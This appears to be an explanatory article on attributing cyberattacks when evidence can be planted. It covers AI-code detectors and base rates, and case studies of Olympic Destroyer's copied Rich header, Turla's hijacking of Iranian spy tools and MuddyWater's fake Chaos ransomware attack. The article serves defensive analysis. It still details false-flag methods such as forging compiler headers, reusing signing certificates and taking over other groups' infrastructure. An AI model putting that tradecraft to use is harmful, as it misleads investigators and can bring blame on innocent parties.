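# Telling AI-written malware from human-written malware when evidence can be planted

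## How attacks are attributed, and what an AI-code detector claims

In computer security, attribution means judging, with some degree of confidence, who carried out a cyberattack. Security companies and intelligence agencies base this judgment on attackers' working habits and the traces they leave in their programs and servers. Now that language models can write working software, analysts also ask whether a person or a model wrote a piece of malware (malicious software) and which of them gave the commands during a break-in. Both kinds of judgment rest on evidence that an attacker can plant, alter or remove.

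AI authorship matters for attribution because programmers' habits can connect one program to another. If a model wrote the code, some of those habits are the model's, and many people use the same model. Authorship also bears on how capable an attacker is. *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) treats the labour behind an attack as a clue to its source. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, used four or five previously unknown software flaws, and its makers must have tested it on centrifuges of the same type, which few governments could have done. If a model can do much of the work of finding flaws and writing code, the flaws and code become weaker evidence of a large organisation, though the centrifuges would be just as hard to get. Other people only want to measure how much crime uses AI and whether that share is rising.

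### From traces to a name

Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan, both then at King's College London, divide attribution into three levels. The tactical level covers how the intrusion worked, such as which email let the attackers in and what their code did next. The operational level covers the design of the whole campaign and the profile of whoever ran it. At the strategic level, senior analysts and officials judge who is responsible, why they did it and what response the attack deserves. An investigation can start at any level, and findings at one level prompt new questions at the others.

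Attribution tends to become less certain as investigators move from technical questions to questions of motive. They may learn from a log file how an intruder got in, but not why. More technical detail does not help much, but sources from outside the attacked network do. When American investigators looked into Moonlight Maze, a series of break-ins at US government agencies that came to light in 1998, they also used intercepted communications, human sources and old overhead images of suspect buildings, which they checked for newly installed communications equipment. According to Rid and Buchanan, they needed this material to attribute the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty. Private companies have much less of this evidence, and a program that examines only code has none of it.

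Most public attribution therefore relies on indicators, which are traces that serve as evidence about an attack. One indicator is shared code. Researchers were reasonably certain that Stuxnet's authors also wrote a later spying tool, Duqu, because the two shared modules that were not in general circulation. Shared infrastructure can also link attacks, since attackers reuse servers to save money. Timing can suggest a location. US prosecutors alleged that five Chinese officers ran their control servers during Shanghai business hours and switched them off at lunchtime. Language is another indicator, such as the Spanish slang and Spanish language settings that analysts found in malware named Careto. Targets and motive also help narrow the list of suspects. One spying program searched for the terms "NATO" and "EU Energy Dialogue", which a credit card thief would be unlikely to look for.

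Each of these has another possible explanation. In *Wave your false flags! Deception tactics muddying attribution in targeted attacks*, Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade (2016), who both worked at the security company Kaspersky, reviewed the common indicators alongside cases in which they believed attackers had tampered with the evidence. The table summarizes their review.

| Indicator | What analysts infer | Why it can mislead |
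|---|---|---|
| Compilation time, a stamp showing when someone built the program | Working hours, and so a time zone | The stamp is easy to alter |
| Text strings, folder paths, document metadata | Native language, user names, project names | Malware from the spy group Cloud Atlas held Arabic and Hindi text and the phrase "God_Save_The_Queen" |
| Servers and the connections to them | A known group returning, sometimes its location | Cloud Atlas appeared to work mainly from South Korea, but was routing its traffic through hacked home routers |
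| Malware family | The group that guards that tool | Teams share tools, developers leave, source code leaks; the group Turla once installed unrelated Chinese malware as a decoy |
| Reused code, passwords and encryption keys | A link between older and newer attacks | Leaked or shared code carries the link to whoever has it |
| Exploits, code that takes advantage of a software flaw | A common author or supplier | A dealer may sell to two buyers; one group reused another's exploit within a couple of days |
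| Choice of victims | Who stands to gain | Several groups may want the same target; the victims of Wild Neutron, perhaps a mercenary group, fitted no single sponsor |

In their view, the choice of victims is the hardest of these to fake because it depends on real conflicts outside the computer. It also requires the most interpretation.

Showing that an indicator was planted usually requires knowing who the real attacker was, and Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade openly relied on what they called rumours about which countries stood behind which groups. They also withheld some data for legal and commercial reasons. Cloud Atlas's mix of languages could have come from borrowed code. TigerMilk, an unidentified group that attacked Peruvian institutions in 2015, is a clearer case because the argument for planting doesn't depend on knowing who the group was. It signed its malware with the same stolen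 digital certificate that Stuxnet carried. The certificate had expired in 2010, so it no longer helped the malware get past security controls, and the two researchers could think of no use for it except to cast blame on Stuxnet's makers.

Analysts usually look for several indicators that agree. *Six Signals for Threat Attribution*, by the security specialist Lenny Zeltser, groups the evidence under victims, what the attackers were after, their methods, their tools, traces of identity, and infrastructure. Each kind of evidence is partial, and the case is strongest when several kinds agree. But agreement is weaker evidence when the indicators are not independent. Someone who reuses another group's tool also gets its text strings and coding habits, so three matches may reflect a single act of copying. Forgery can also be more selective, as with the false header in Olympic Destroyer, the malware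 that hit the 2018 Winter Olympics.

### False flags and their audience

A planted indicator is a trace that an attacker leaves to mislead investigators. A false flag is a whole operation that poses as the work of another actor. The term comes from naval warfare, where ships flew other nations' flags. Maurer (2017), in *When States Pretend to Be Terrorists or Hacktivists in Cyberspace*, uses a narrower definition in which the other actor must be real. An invented online persona hides the attacker without framing anyone, but a victim who believes a false flag of this kind may retaliate against an innocent party.

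In practice, an attacker can invent a group and frame a real organisation at the same time. One method Maurer lists is to make up a hacktivist group that claims a connection to the Islamic State. Something close to this happened in April 2015, when a group calling itself the "Cyber Caliphate" claimed an attack that knocked the French broadcaster TV5Monde off air. French investigators soon suspected APT28, a hacking group with links to Russian military intelligence.

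A false flag may be meant to fool the public rather than investigators. The Cipher Brief, a national security news outlet, argued that the aim may be to undermine public confidence in attribution and so weaken the political will to respond. Intelligence services can check the forensic evidence against intercepts and informants. Robert Dannenberg, a former CIA division chief, told the outlet that these operations are mostly meant to confuse the public and seldom fool the services for long. If so, a crude forgery can still mislead the public after specialists have recognised it. Maurer describes another possibility, that a state wants one capable rival to recognise its role while most other countries remain unaware.

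Nobody knows how common false flags are. Maurer said in 2017 that no comprehensive picture existed. James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told The Cipher Brief that there were surprisingly few known instances and that many led back to Russia. Kevin Mandia, head of the security company Mandiant, gave one reason for restraint, according to SC Media, which is that a modern nation may not want everyone else using false flags. Known cases are a poor guide to the total because they include only the false flags that somebody detected. *Wave your false flags!*, Kaspersky's introduction to the 2016 catalogue on Securelist, warned that attackers read published threat research and learn from its methods.

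### Stating how sure one is

Attribution is an estimate, so analysts state how likely it is to be correct. *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence, sets the best-known scale, in which "likely" means a probability of 55 to 80 per cent, "very likely" 80 to 95, and "almost certain" 95 to 99. Analysts state their confidence separately, to describe the quality of the sources and reasoning behind the estimate. They may not put confidence and likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them.

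Security companies have borrowed the vocabulary. In Sophos' *Explanation of Confidence and Estimative Language*, high confidence requires consistent reporting from multiple sources, few assumptions and a low potential for deception, and even then the judgment might be wrong. A high potential for deception is one mark of low confidence, so indicators that all point the same way can still get a low rating if an attacker could easily have planted them. Officials speaking in public are sometimes less careful. SC Media reported that Rob Joyce, then head of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency, said confidence is "100 percent" when the White House names a culprit from the podium, although ODNI's scale stops at 99.

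### Who is responsible, who wrote the code, who ran the attack

Even without AI, investigators might attribute an attack to a machine, to the person pressing the keys, or to the party ultimately responsible. In *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, Herbert Lin imagines an attack on a US military computer in San Francisco. The traffic comes from an 84-year-old woman's computer in Arkansas, which has been hijacked by George, a Chinese citizen in Greece. George belongs to a Russian crime group whose boss recently had dinner with a friend in Russia's security service, and the friend mentioned that he was having trouble with the San Francisco site. Which kind of attribution investigators need depends on what they mean to do with it. For example, they need to identify the machine to block the traffic, but the responsible party to impose sanctions.

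AI complicates the middle of this chain. A model may now do what George did at the keyboard, and the malware may come from a model, from George, or from a stranger who sold it to him. Three questions need separate answers: who is responsible, who or what wrote the code, and who or what ran the attack. An officer in a military unit and a teenager at home can both get code from the same model, so proof that a model wrote it doesn't establish who is responsible.

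Marius Baciu, in *3AM Hits European Schools*, a November 2026 analysis for the security company Bitdefender, sorts attacks that involve AI into three categories:

- In an AI-generated attack, a model writes the malware itself, often in bulk. Bitdefender put the "vibeware" of the hacking group APT36 here. The product is AI-written malware.
- In an AI-assisted attack, people still engineer the tools, and AI makes them faster at it. The company judged that the makers of the SilkParasite campaign had worked this way.
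- In an AI-operated attack, a model works the intrusion: it chooses the commands, reads the results and adjusts.

The first two categories describe how people came by the malware, and the third describes who or what is running the attack, so a model could run a break-in using only tools that people wrote, and a person could run one with malware that a model wrote. Baciu also concedes that real cases fall between the categories, including the ransomware attack in the title, in which a person seemed to be doing some of the work and a model the rest.

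The difference between "generated" and "assisted" code is a matter of degree. If a person designs a program, a model drafts most of the functions and the person repairs them, either label is defensible. Programs also had mixed authorship before AI. Meng, Miller and Jun pointed out in *Identifying Multiple Authors in a Binary Program* that most modern software, including malware, contains code from several authors, while existing techniques for identifying authors assumed only one. A detector that has to label a whole file "AI-written" or "human-written" makes a similar assumption.

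### What a classifier's answer means

An AI-code detector is a classifier, a program that learns from examples how to sort items into categories. Its developers collect code they know was written by people or by models, and label each piece accordingly. A training procedure then finds the combination of measurable features, such as comment length, choice of names and layout, that best separates the two groups. The classifier gives each new program a score and labels it "AI-written" if the score is above a threshold. The label means that the code resembles the model-written examples more than the human-written ones. It does not identify who is behind the code, and someone can change the result by planting or removing the signs the classifier relies on.

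Even when no one has planted evidence, a classifier can label human-written code AI-written or miss code that an AI wrote. Its false positive rate is the share of human-written items that it labels AI-written, and its detection rate is the share of AI-written items that it catches. To judge how far to trust a particular "AI-written" label, an analyst also needs the base rate, which is the share of AI-written items among everything examined.

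Suppose a classifier has a detection rate of 90 per cent and a false positive rate of 5 per cent, and a company runs it on 10,000 malware samples of which 1 per cent are AI-written. It catches 90 of the 100 AI-written samples. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 human-written ones. Of the 585 flagged samples, about 15 per cent really are AI-written. If the base rate were 30 per cent, the same classifier would be right about 89 per cent of the samples it flagged. With b for the base rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false positive rate, the share of correct flags is

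b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f).

This is a problem for anyone trying to count AI-written malware, because the base rate is what they want to find. Treating all 585 flags as correct would put the AI-written share at 5.85 per cent, nearly six times the true figure. Subtracting f from the flagged share and dividing by d − f corrects the estimate, here giving exactly 1 per cent. But the correction depends on an accurate estimate of f. If the real false positive rate on that company's samples were 5.85 per cent instead of 5, the classifier would flag 585 samples, on average, in a collection with no AI-written malware.

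## Olympic Destroyer, 2018: a forged compiler fingerprint

On 9 February 2018, as the Winter Olympics were about to open in Pyeongchang, South Korea, malware now called Olympic Destroyer shut down computers that the organisers and their contractors relied on. Reporters at the ceremony lost their Wi-Fi, and the Olympic website went offline, so ticket holders could not print their tickets. The organisers needed about 12 hours to restore everything. Three days after the attack, Mercer and Rascagneres of Cisco Talos, the networking company's security research group, published an analysis of the malware. Kaspersky's *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry*, which followed in March, reported that the attack had also hit a hotel at a nearby ski resort, where it stopped the ski lifts and gates.

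Olympic Destroyer was a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. On each computer it stole passwords, added them to a list inside a new copy of itself, and used them to log in elsewhere on the network. Mercer and Rascagneres found 44 accounts in the malware. As the list grew, it recorded where each copy had been, and Kaspersky used the lists to trace the outbreak to at least three starting points: the French IT company Atos, the ski resort hotels and the organisers' own server. The malware's destructive part, called a wiper, overwrote files on shared network drives for an hour. It then deleted backups and logs, disabled Windows services and left the computer unable to restart.

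### Similarities to malware from three countries

Code comparison soon produced three sets of suspects. Mercer and Rascagneres noted that the malware shared techniques with NotPetya and BadRabbit, two destructive outbreaks of 2017 that the British government would later blame on Russian military intelligence. On the same day, the Israeli company Intezer announced links to Chinese hacking groups. Other researchers saw similarities to malware from Lazarus, a group widely believed to work for North Korea.

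Two weeks later Cisco Talos reviewed this evidence and found an alternative explanation for almost all of it. Intezer had calculated that Olympic Destroyer shared 18.5 per cent of its code with a password-stealing tool used by APT3, one of the Chinese groups. But APT3 had based its tool on Mimikatz, a freely available program, so both sets of attackers could have taken the code from there. Intezer also found a function for generating encryption keys that it had previously seen only in the malware of APT10, another Chinese group. Talos had no ready explanation for this function and left open the possibility that it was a slip by the malware's author.

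The North Korean clues were more specific. Olympic Destroyer looked for a file called evtchk.txt, and the thieves who robbed a bank in Bangladesh in 2016 had used one called evtchk.bat. Researchers attribute that theft to Bluenoroff, an offshoot of Lazarus. Bluenoroff's wiper and Olympic Destroyer's both overwrote only the opening bytes of large files, and Talos knew of no other malware that worked in exactly this way. Talos considered this stronger evidence than the file name. But the defence company BAE Systems had already published both details, so anyone who wanted to implicate Lazarus could have looked them up.

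Some evidence pointed to Russia. Olympic Destroyer spread through a network much as NotPetya did and passed stolen passwords between its components by the same method. It also contained four unused data structures from a published demonstration of EternalBlue, a Windows exploit that NotPetya had used. Talos thought the author had probably left them as a trap for analysts, though they could also have been the remains of an unfinished feature. Microsoft's security team announced that the malware used a related exploit, EternalRomance, but withdrew the claim a couple of days later.

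*Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed*, by the threat intelligence company Recorded Future, gives a more general reason why the comparisons disagreed. A program can calculate the exact percentage of bytes two files share, but someone still has to decide how much similarity is enough to suggest a common author. If analysts accept a match on a few functions or less, they can make a plausible case for North Korea, China or Russia. Recorded Future found small but consistent overlaps with several Lazarus malware families, but it declined to name anyone and suggested that such a mixture might be a deliberate attempt to confuse researchers.

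### The Rich header and a perfect match

Kaspersky then found what looked like a much stronger clue in the malware's Rich header, a short record of how the program was built. When a programmer builds a Windows program with Microsoft's Visual Studio, a tool called the linker joins the separately compiled pieces into one file. Since 1997, the linker has also written a Rich header into every such file. Poslušný and Kálnai (2020), in *Rich Headers*, explain that each entry identifies a tool, its build number and the number of times it was used. For example, if a program has three C++ source files, the entry for the C++ compiler has a count of three.

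The header can help link malware because two programs with the same header probably came from the same set of tools and a very similar project. Forgery also seemed unlikely. Microsoft never documented the header or gave programmers a way to switch it off, so most attackers would have left it in their programs without knowing it was there. Few researchers paid attention to it either, and the slides for the same project, Kálnai and Poslušný's *Rich Headers* (2019), list only three publications on the subject between 1997 and the Olympic attack. In Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* (2018), Vitaly Kamluk, who led the company's research team in the Asia-Pacific region, said that to the company's knowledge nobody had used this kind of evidence for attribution before. He thought the attackers predicted that someone would find the evidence and counted on the forgery being very hard to prove.

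Seven months before the attack, Webster, Kolosnjaji and colleagues (2017) had called the header "little-studied" in *Finding the Needle* and recommended it to security analysts, partly because it could reveal "potentially distinct actors". An attacker who read the paper would have learned that analysts might soon be checking the header.

Kaspersky had an automated system that compared such features across its collection of files. For the Olympic Destroyer wiper, the system reported a 100 per cent match with known Lazarus malware and no overlap with any other file, clean or malicious, that the company had seen. A 100 per cent match would pass any threshold, so this seemed to answer Recorded Future's objection that thresholds were too low.

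The score was correct in that the two headers were identical, but it couldn't show whether the header belonged to the program it was in. The system compared one header with others, and a copied header matches the original perfectly.

The lack of any other match didn't help with this either. It showed that two unrelated programs were very unlikely to have this header by coincidence, but not how likely an attacker was to copy it. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a new Lazarus program would have this header, and a one-in-a-million chance that someone else's program would have it by accident. A match is then 500,000 times likelier if Lazarus wrote the program. Now suppose there is also a 1 per cent chance that another attacker would copy the header on purpose. The match is now only about 50 times likelier if Lazarus wrote it. With m for the chance of a match if Lazarus is the author,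 c for the chance of a coincidence and k for the chance of deliberate copying, the ratio is

m / (k + (1 − k) × c).

These figures are invented, but the problem is general. Once copying is much more likely than coincidence, k determines the result, and comparing the header with another million files barely changes it.

The match was arguably too exact. The header lists the tools and also counts the pieces of a program, so a new program by the same team would probably have different counts unless it was nearly the same project. Kaspersky's technical account says that the overlap, discovered on 13 February, seemed "too good to be true" and felt like a false flag from the beginning. The company's press release says instead that the match and other similarities first led researchers to a preliminary conclusion that Lazarus was responsible, and that they reconsidered only after the investigation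 in South Korea turned up inconsistencies. Different members of the team may have reacted differently, but if the press release is right, the forgery fooled the researchers for a while before they exposed it.

### Checking the header against the program

According to its header, the Olympic wiper was built with Visual Studio 6, which dates from 1998. That was true of the Bluenoroff program with the same header, but not of the wiper. Kaspersky noticed that the wiper referred to a Windows library newer than Visual Studio 6 and began with startup code that comes only from Visual Studio 2010. Microsoft's linker would have recorded the 2010 tools in the header, but the header didn't list them. It listed Visual Studio 6 components that the program didn't contain.

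Kaspersky reconstructed the wiper's source code and built it with Visual Studio 2010 to see what the header should have looked like. The new program was almost identical to the wiper, but its header was completely different. The new header recorded 99 imports (Windows functions that a program uses), while the wiper's recorded 77. Kaspersky wrote that the only reasonable conclusion was that someone had deliberately copied the header from a Bluenoroff sample.

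The same check applies to other planted indicators, because the parts of a program come from the same build and should be consistent. For example, the choice of compiler affects the startup code, the libraries and the header, so a false statement about the compiler has to agree with all of them. A forger who changes one trace may not know which others an investigator will compare it with, and the investigator needs to find only one contradiction that has no innocent explanation.

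Some contradictions have innocent explanations. The Bluenoroff header contained entries from a 2003 version of Microsoft's tools, which seems odd for a program built with Visual Studio 6. Kaspersky's explanation was that a programmer had used an old compiler with a newer set of Windows libraries, which is possible. But Microsoft's standard linker cannot produce a program with 2010 startup code and no record of the 2010 tools. Even if the header had matched the program, that would not have shown it was genuine, since another group could have used the same old tools.

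The mismatch shows that the header was false. This proof of planting doesn't depend on knowing who the real attacker was, unlike the proof in many of the cases in Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade's 2016 catalogue.

A second version of the wiper supported this conclusion. Someone in France uploaded it to a malware-scanning service on the afternoon of the attack, and its header appeared genuine. Its compilation time was 10:42 GMT that day, more than an hour and a half after the attack on the ski hotels began. It also lacked the hour's delay before shutting the computer down. Kaspersky thinks the attackers wanted faster results as the ceremony approached, rebuilt the wiper in a hurry and forgot to add the fake header. That they forgot is a guess, and compilation times are easy to alter. But even without the time stamp, the two versions show that the attackers' tools did not normally produce the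 Lazarus header.

Evidence from outside the file also made Lazarus an unlikely suspect. A hotel in Pyeongchang county gave Kaspersky access to one of its infected servers, and the company traced the attackers' connections from there. The attackers had rented a server through a Bulgarian reseller and managed it through NordVPN, a commercial service that hides a user's location. They had also used the hosting service MonoVM. Kaspersky had previously seen these services and several of the attackers' other methods in the work of Sofacy, the Russian-speaking group also known as APT28.

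Olympic Destroyer and Lazarus's malware both had password-protected parts. Lazarus used passwords of 30 characters or more and never stored them in the malware. Olympic Destroyer's password was "123", and the worm had to carry it because it spread by itself, with nobody to type the password in. This made the protection almost useless, and Kaspersky doubted that a group with Lazarus's habits would have bothered with it. A North Korean motive was also hard to explain, since the sister of the country's leader, Kim Jong-un, was attending the opening ceremony.

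Igor Soumenkov, the Kaspersky researcher who noticed the mismatch, said at a conference that March that the company had "100% confidence this is not Lazarus Group", according to Dark Reading's *Olympic Destroyer's 'False Flag' Changes the Game* (2018). The header evidence alone doesn't support that certainty, because Lazarus could have planted its own header in the hope that investigators would find the forgery and rule the group out. Kaspersky rejects this possibility in its written report, arguing that Lazarus had no rational motive for the attack and could not have known whether researchers would be skilled enough to find the forgery. These are good reasons, but they depend on a judgment about how Lazarus thinks.

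Kaspersky was more careful about naming a culprit and left the attribution open. Anyone can buy the services that Sofacy used, and a year earlier Kaspersky had reported that Lazarus planted Russian clues in attacks on banks. Kaspersky considered whether Sofacy was taking revenge on Lazarus or someone else was now framing Sofacy.

Analysts still use the Rich header. A year after the forgery, Dubyk (2019), in *Leveraging the PE Rich Header for Static Malware Linking and Detection*, recommended it for linking malware samples, citing a finding by Webster and colleagues that 71 per cent of malicious Windows programs contain one. Mertens (2026), in *Some Malicious PE Stats*, used it as one of three ways to identify the compilers used to build malicious programs, but warned readers never to trust such data because people can tamper with it.

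### Talos's case against relying on software alone

Cisco Talos published its review on 26 February 2018, before Kaspersky made the forged header public, and did not rely on it. Talos argued that the available evidence was contradictory and that nobody could attribute the malware unambiguously from it without traditional intelligence sources. Attackers already share a lot of code, and when they also plant similarities, an analyst who has only the malware can't easily tell a forgery from ordinary borrowing.

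Talos also pointed out that the organisations with the best evidence may be the least willing to share it. An intelligence agency that has intercepted the attackers' messages, or has an informant among them, could lose that source by publishing what it knows. Security companies publish quickly and with less evidence. Talos worried that a state facing an accusation could cite a security company that blamed somebody else, even if the company was fooled by a clue the state had planted.

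Kaspersky's discovery supports most of this, but it also shows that software evidence can establish more than Talos's conclusion might suggest. The wiper alone was enough to prove that its strongest link to Lazarus was forged, though not to identify who forged it.

### The American and British attributions

By then, unnamed US officials had blamed Russia. In late February 2018, the Washington Post reported that hackers from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, had carried out the attack and posed as North Koreans, partly by using North Korean internet addresses. Kaspersky complained that such articles contained nothing anyone could verify and only spread rumours.

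In October 2020, the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2020) charged six officers of the GRU's Unit 74455, which security researchers call Sandworm. Prosecutors alleged that in the months before the attack, the unit had studied Lazarus's malware, including its wipers, to imitate it as part of what they called a "false flag" operation. They also alleged that two of the officers had helped write both Olympic Destroyer and NotPetya.

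Much of the indictment concerns things that nobody could learn from a malware sample. One officer allegedly wrote an email posing as an Olympic official on 28 November 2017, and the group sent a version of it to 29 addresses later that day. Another allegedly created email accounts for a phishing campaign using some of the same infrastructure as the malware attack. The attackers extracted passwords from more than 16,000 computers in the network of an unnamed IT contractor and opened files there about the Olympic network. Soon after launching the malware, they logged in to a server in Moscow to look for news of its effects.

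The indictment gives dates and often times for these events, but little of the evidence behind them. The details suggest that investigators had records from email providers, servers and the victims' networks. In the accompanying press release, *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020), the US Department of Justice thanks several foreign governments, Britain's intelligence services, Google, Facebook, Twitter and Cisco's Talos group for their help. None of this explains how prosecutors knew that the unit had studied Lazarus's malware, the allegation most directly relevant to the false flag. The release also notes that the charges are only accusations.

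Prosecutors cited Russia's doping scandal as the motive. On 5 December 2017 the International Olympic Committee suspended the Russian Olympic Committee and barred Russian athletes from competing under their own flag. By 21 December the attackers were inside the networks of two IT companies working for the Games. But according to the indictment, preparations for the phishing campaign began in early November, a month before the suspension, so the ban cannot have prompted the campaign, though the wider dispute over doping was already several years old.

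Prosecutors said in the indictment that the attackers launched the wiper on the IT contractor's network at about 7:42 p.m. in Korea (10:42 GMT). The wiper that lacked the fake header has a compilation time of 10:42 GMT. If both times are accurate, the attackers were still building the malware moments before they used it, which would make Kaspersky's account of a rushed job more believable.

If the indictment's charges are true, the similarities to NotPetya that Talos found may reflect the work of the same programmers, and the theory that looked weakest of the three was right. Talos was still right not to rely on that theory in 2018, because other attackers had access to the same tools and techniques. Kaspersky's clues about Sofacy pointed to the right agency but the wrong unit, since researchers track Sofacy and Sandworm as separate groups.

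The British government announced its own attribution on 19 October 2020, the day the American charges became public. *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020) states that the GRU unit tried to pass itself off as both North Korean and Chinese hackers. It does not say which of the Chinese clues were deliberate, so the overlap with APT3 may have been an accident of using Mimikatz. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre assessed "with high confidence" that the unit was "almost certainly (95%+)" responsible for this and a series of other attacks. The American standards rule out combining confidence and likelihood in this way.

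The statement says the attackers used capabilities already associated with the unit, and refers readers to the government's framework for assessments that draw on all types of intelligence. It includes no technical evidence that an outsider could check. London and Washington agree, but their findings are not independent, because British intelligence had helped the American investigation. The Business Standard's *US, Britain call out Russian hacking spree, cyberattacks against Olympics* reported at the time that Moscow had repeatedly denied the allegations.

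## Turla and MuddyWater: working behind another group's tools or name

Kaspersky could expose the forged header in Olympic Destroyer because the header contradicted the rest of the program. An attacker who takes over another group's real tools leaves no such contradiction. The code, encryption keys and server addresses are consistent with each other, and an analyst can correctly identify their owner but still blame the wrong group for the attack.

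In October 2019, after a two-year investigation, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US National Security Agency (NSA) announced that the spy group Turla had been using an Iranian spy group's tools as cover. Turla had suspected links to Russia's Federal Security Service, according to Computer Weekly.

### Turla's use of Iranian tools

The NCSC published advisories in November 2017 and January 2018 about the malware Neuron and Nautilus, which Turla used alongside a toolkit called Snake. The NCSC's *Turla group exploits Iranian APT to expand coverage of victims* (2019) added that both were "very likely Iranian in origin". The people behind the malware almost certainly did not know that Turla was using it.

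Turla had broken into the computers that an Iranian group used to run its operations. It copied lists of current victims, passwords and the code needed to build new versions of Neuron. It also took keystroke logs of the Iranian operators at work.

Turla first tried the Iranian tools on networks where it already had Snake running, then used them against new victims. It also checked internet addresses in at least 35 countries for a backdoor that the Iranians might already have installed. The NSA (2019) named Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates among those countries. Where Turla found the backdoor, it appeared to use it to get in and then install more tools. It also logged in to the control panels of another Iranian tool, Poison Frog, and sent infected computers commands to download additional software.

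A victim could therefore have Iranian malware that Turla had installed, or Turla malware that had come from an Iranian server. An analyst who traced the malware in the first case, or the server in the second, would have found a real connection to Iran but identified the wrong operator.

In June 2019, Symantec's *Waterbug* (the company's name for Turla) still described Neuron as the group's own custom malware. Anyone relying on it might have made the opposite mistake and blamed Russia for an Iranian break-in.

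### How the agencies told the groups apart

The order of connections was one of the main clues. On some computers, the malware seemed to have come from an address that security researchers associated with Iranian groups, and Turla's servers connected to the same copy later. On others, Turla already had access through Snake, and every connection the agencies saw came from Turla's servers. An analyst with only a copy of the malware would not have known any of this.

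The malware accepted only commands encrypted with the right keys, so Turla must have had them. That doesn't show whether Turla stole the keys or the Iranians shared them, but Turla's search for the Iranian backdoors makes sharing less likely. Investigators recovered a log from one Snake victim showing that Turla had scanned more than 3,500 addresses and marked some "MAY BE SHELL". The NCSC concluded that Turla knew a lot about the Iranian tools but did not fully know where they were, and a partner could presumably have asked for their locations. Turla's theft of files and keystroke logs also looks more like spying than cooperation.

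Outsiders can't check much of this. The agencies had to know which servers belonged to which group, and they published no server addresses. The only indicators in the advisory are two phrases from the scanning log.

Symantec had given more detail about one victim in the Middle East. The Iranian group, which it calls Crambus and others call OilRig or APT34, had been in the victim's network since at least November 2017. A Turla tool appeared on one computer on 11 January 2018. The next day, that computer downloaded a heavily modified version of Mimikatz, a password-stealing program, from a known Crambus server. The program was wrapped in a custom packer (code that disguises a program) that Symantec had seen only in Turla's malware.

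The October advisory weakened part of this argument. Symantec had inferred that only Turla used the packer, because the packer also appeared on the program that installed Neuron. If Neuron was Iranian, the packer could have been too. Symantec also had other evidence. The same copy of Mimikatz had turned up in only one other attack, in Britain in 2017, where a known Turla tool had installed it. The agencies also found that Turla had used its own servers to log in to Poison Frog control panels, and they cited Symantec's case. So Symantec's overall conclusion seems right, though one reason for it was doubtful.

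It is less clear that Turla wanted to frame Iran. Symantec noted that Turla used its own servers against other computers on the same network, which would have been an odd choice for a false flag. Turla may have wanted only a way in, or it may have noticed the Iranian intrusion and taken the chance to confuse investigators. The agencies said only that Turla was pursuing its own intelligence requirements. Real indicators can mislead an investigator even if nobody left them for that purpose.

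### A ransom demand without encryption

A ransomware gang's name can also mislead. These gangs usually encrypt a victim's files and demand money to unlock them, and many also threaten to publish stolen data. Some rent their software and websites to outside partners, called affiliates, who carry out the attacks. Chaos, one such service, has operated since February 2025 and had claimed 36 victims by late March 2026.

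Early in 2026 the security company Rapid7 investigated what looked like a Chaos attack. Rapid7's *Muddying the Tracks* (May 2026) describes how the attackers contacted employees through Microsoft Teams and persuaded them to share their screens, type their passwords into text files, and add the attackers' devices to their login security settings. The attackers then installed remote-control programs and a custom backdoor, copied data, and emailed employees to demand a ransom.

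The stolen data later appeared on the Chaos website, and the victim confirmed that it was real. But the attackers apparently hadn't encrypted any files. They had also told employees to look on their desktops for a note with login details for a negotiation chat. Rapid7 searched all the computers and found no such note.

Rapid7 concluded that money was probably not the main goal. With moderate confidence, it linked the attack to MuddyWater, an espionage group affiliated with Iran's Ministry of Intelligence and Security. In SC Media's *Iranian threat group used Chaos ransomware as a ‘false flag,’ researchers say*, Christiaan Beek, the company's vice president of cyber intelligence, said the attack involved extortion and publication but no normal encryption phase, and showed stronger signs of intelligence collection.

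Some criminals demand money for stolen data without encrypting anything, so the missing encryption isn't evidence of Iranian involvement in particular. The defenders may also have interrupted the attack, since Rapid7 noted that security software could detect and stop the backdoor and that the incident had confirmed this. The missing note could have been a mistake. The missing encryption and note give some reason to doubt that this was an ordinary Chaos attack, but the case for MuddyWater depends on the technical links.

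### Testing the certificate

The best-known link is a code-signing certificate, which lets Windows check who signed a program. The program that downloaded the backdoor was signed in the name "Donald Gay". SecurityWeek had reported in March that earlier MuddyWater attacks used a certificate in this name. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the signer of a backdoor called Fakeset had used the same certificate for Stagecomp, a downloader that several security companies attribute to MuddyWater.

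A signature is harder to fake than the Olympic Destroyer header. Nobody can copy it from a published sample onto a new program, because signing requires a secret key. But attackers can steal, buy or share keys. According to Expel, in April 2026 one hacking team got into a support worker's device at the certificate company DigiCert and intercepted certificates intended for customers. That team and a related one have sometimes used the same certificates.

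Two months before Rapid7's report, Check Point Research's *Iranian MOIS Actors & the Cyber Crime Connection* (2026) warned against reading too much into the "Donald Gay" name. Certificates in that name and another, "Amy Cherne", also appeared on files used to deliver CastleLoader, malware that criminals rent to many customers. Check Point suggested that MuddyWater and the criminals might have got their certificates from the same source.

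The list of files at the end of Check Point's report partly answers this objection, because it contains three different "Donald Gay" certificates. Two signed CastleLoader files, and the third, which is the one from Rapid7's investigation, signed only Stagecomp. So the exact certificate is better evidence than the name on it, although one buyer could have obtained all three.

But the third certificate signed only two files on the list, and one of them is the downloader Rapid7 found. The other works the same way. Matching the downloader to itself adds no evidence, so the link depends on whether Stagecomp belongs to MuddyWater. JUMPSEC, another security company, says Google, Microsoft and Kaspersky all attribute Stagecomp to the group. Rapid7 describes the attribution as firm but doesn't explain the evidence behind it, and an outsider can't tell how independently those companies reached their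 conclusions.

Stagecomp seems to be rare. Rapid7 found only two copies in public malware collections, and more would probably have turned up if criminals were renting it out widely.

### Testing the other links

The downloader also contacted a server at moonzonet, a domain that researchers had linked to MuddyWater earlier in 2026. The domain and the certificate aren't fully independent evidence, because the server address was inside the same signed file. But the downloader registered each infected computer with the server and waited for approval before it fetched the backdoor. An attacker who had only copied the program would have been sending victims to its owner, so whoever controlled moonzonet was probably either running the attack or providing a service to the attackers.

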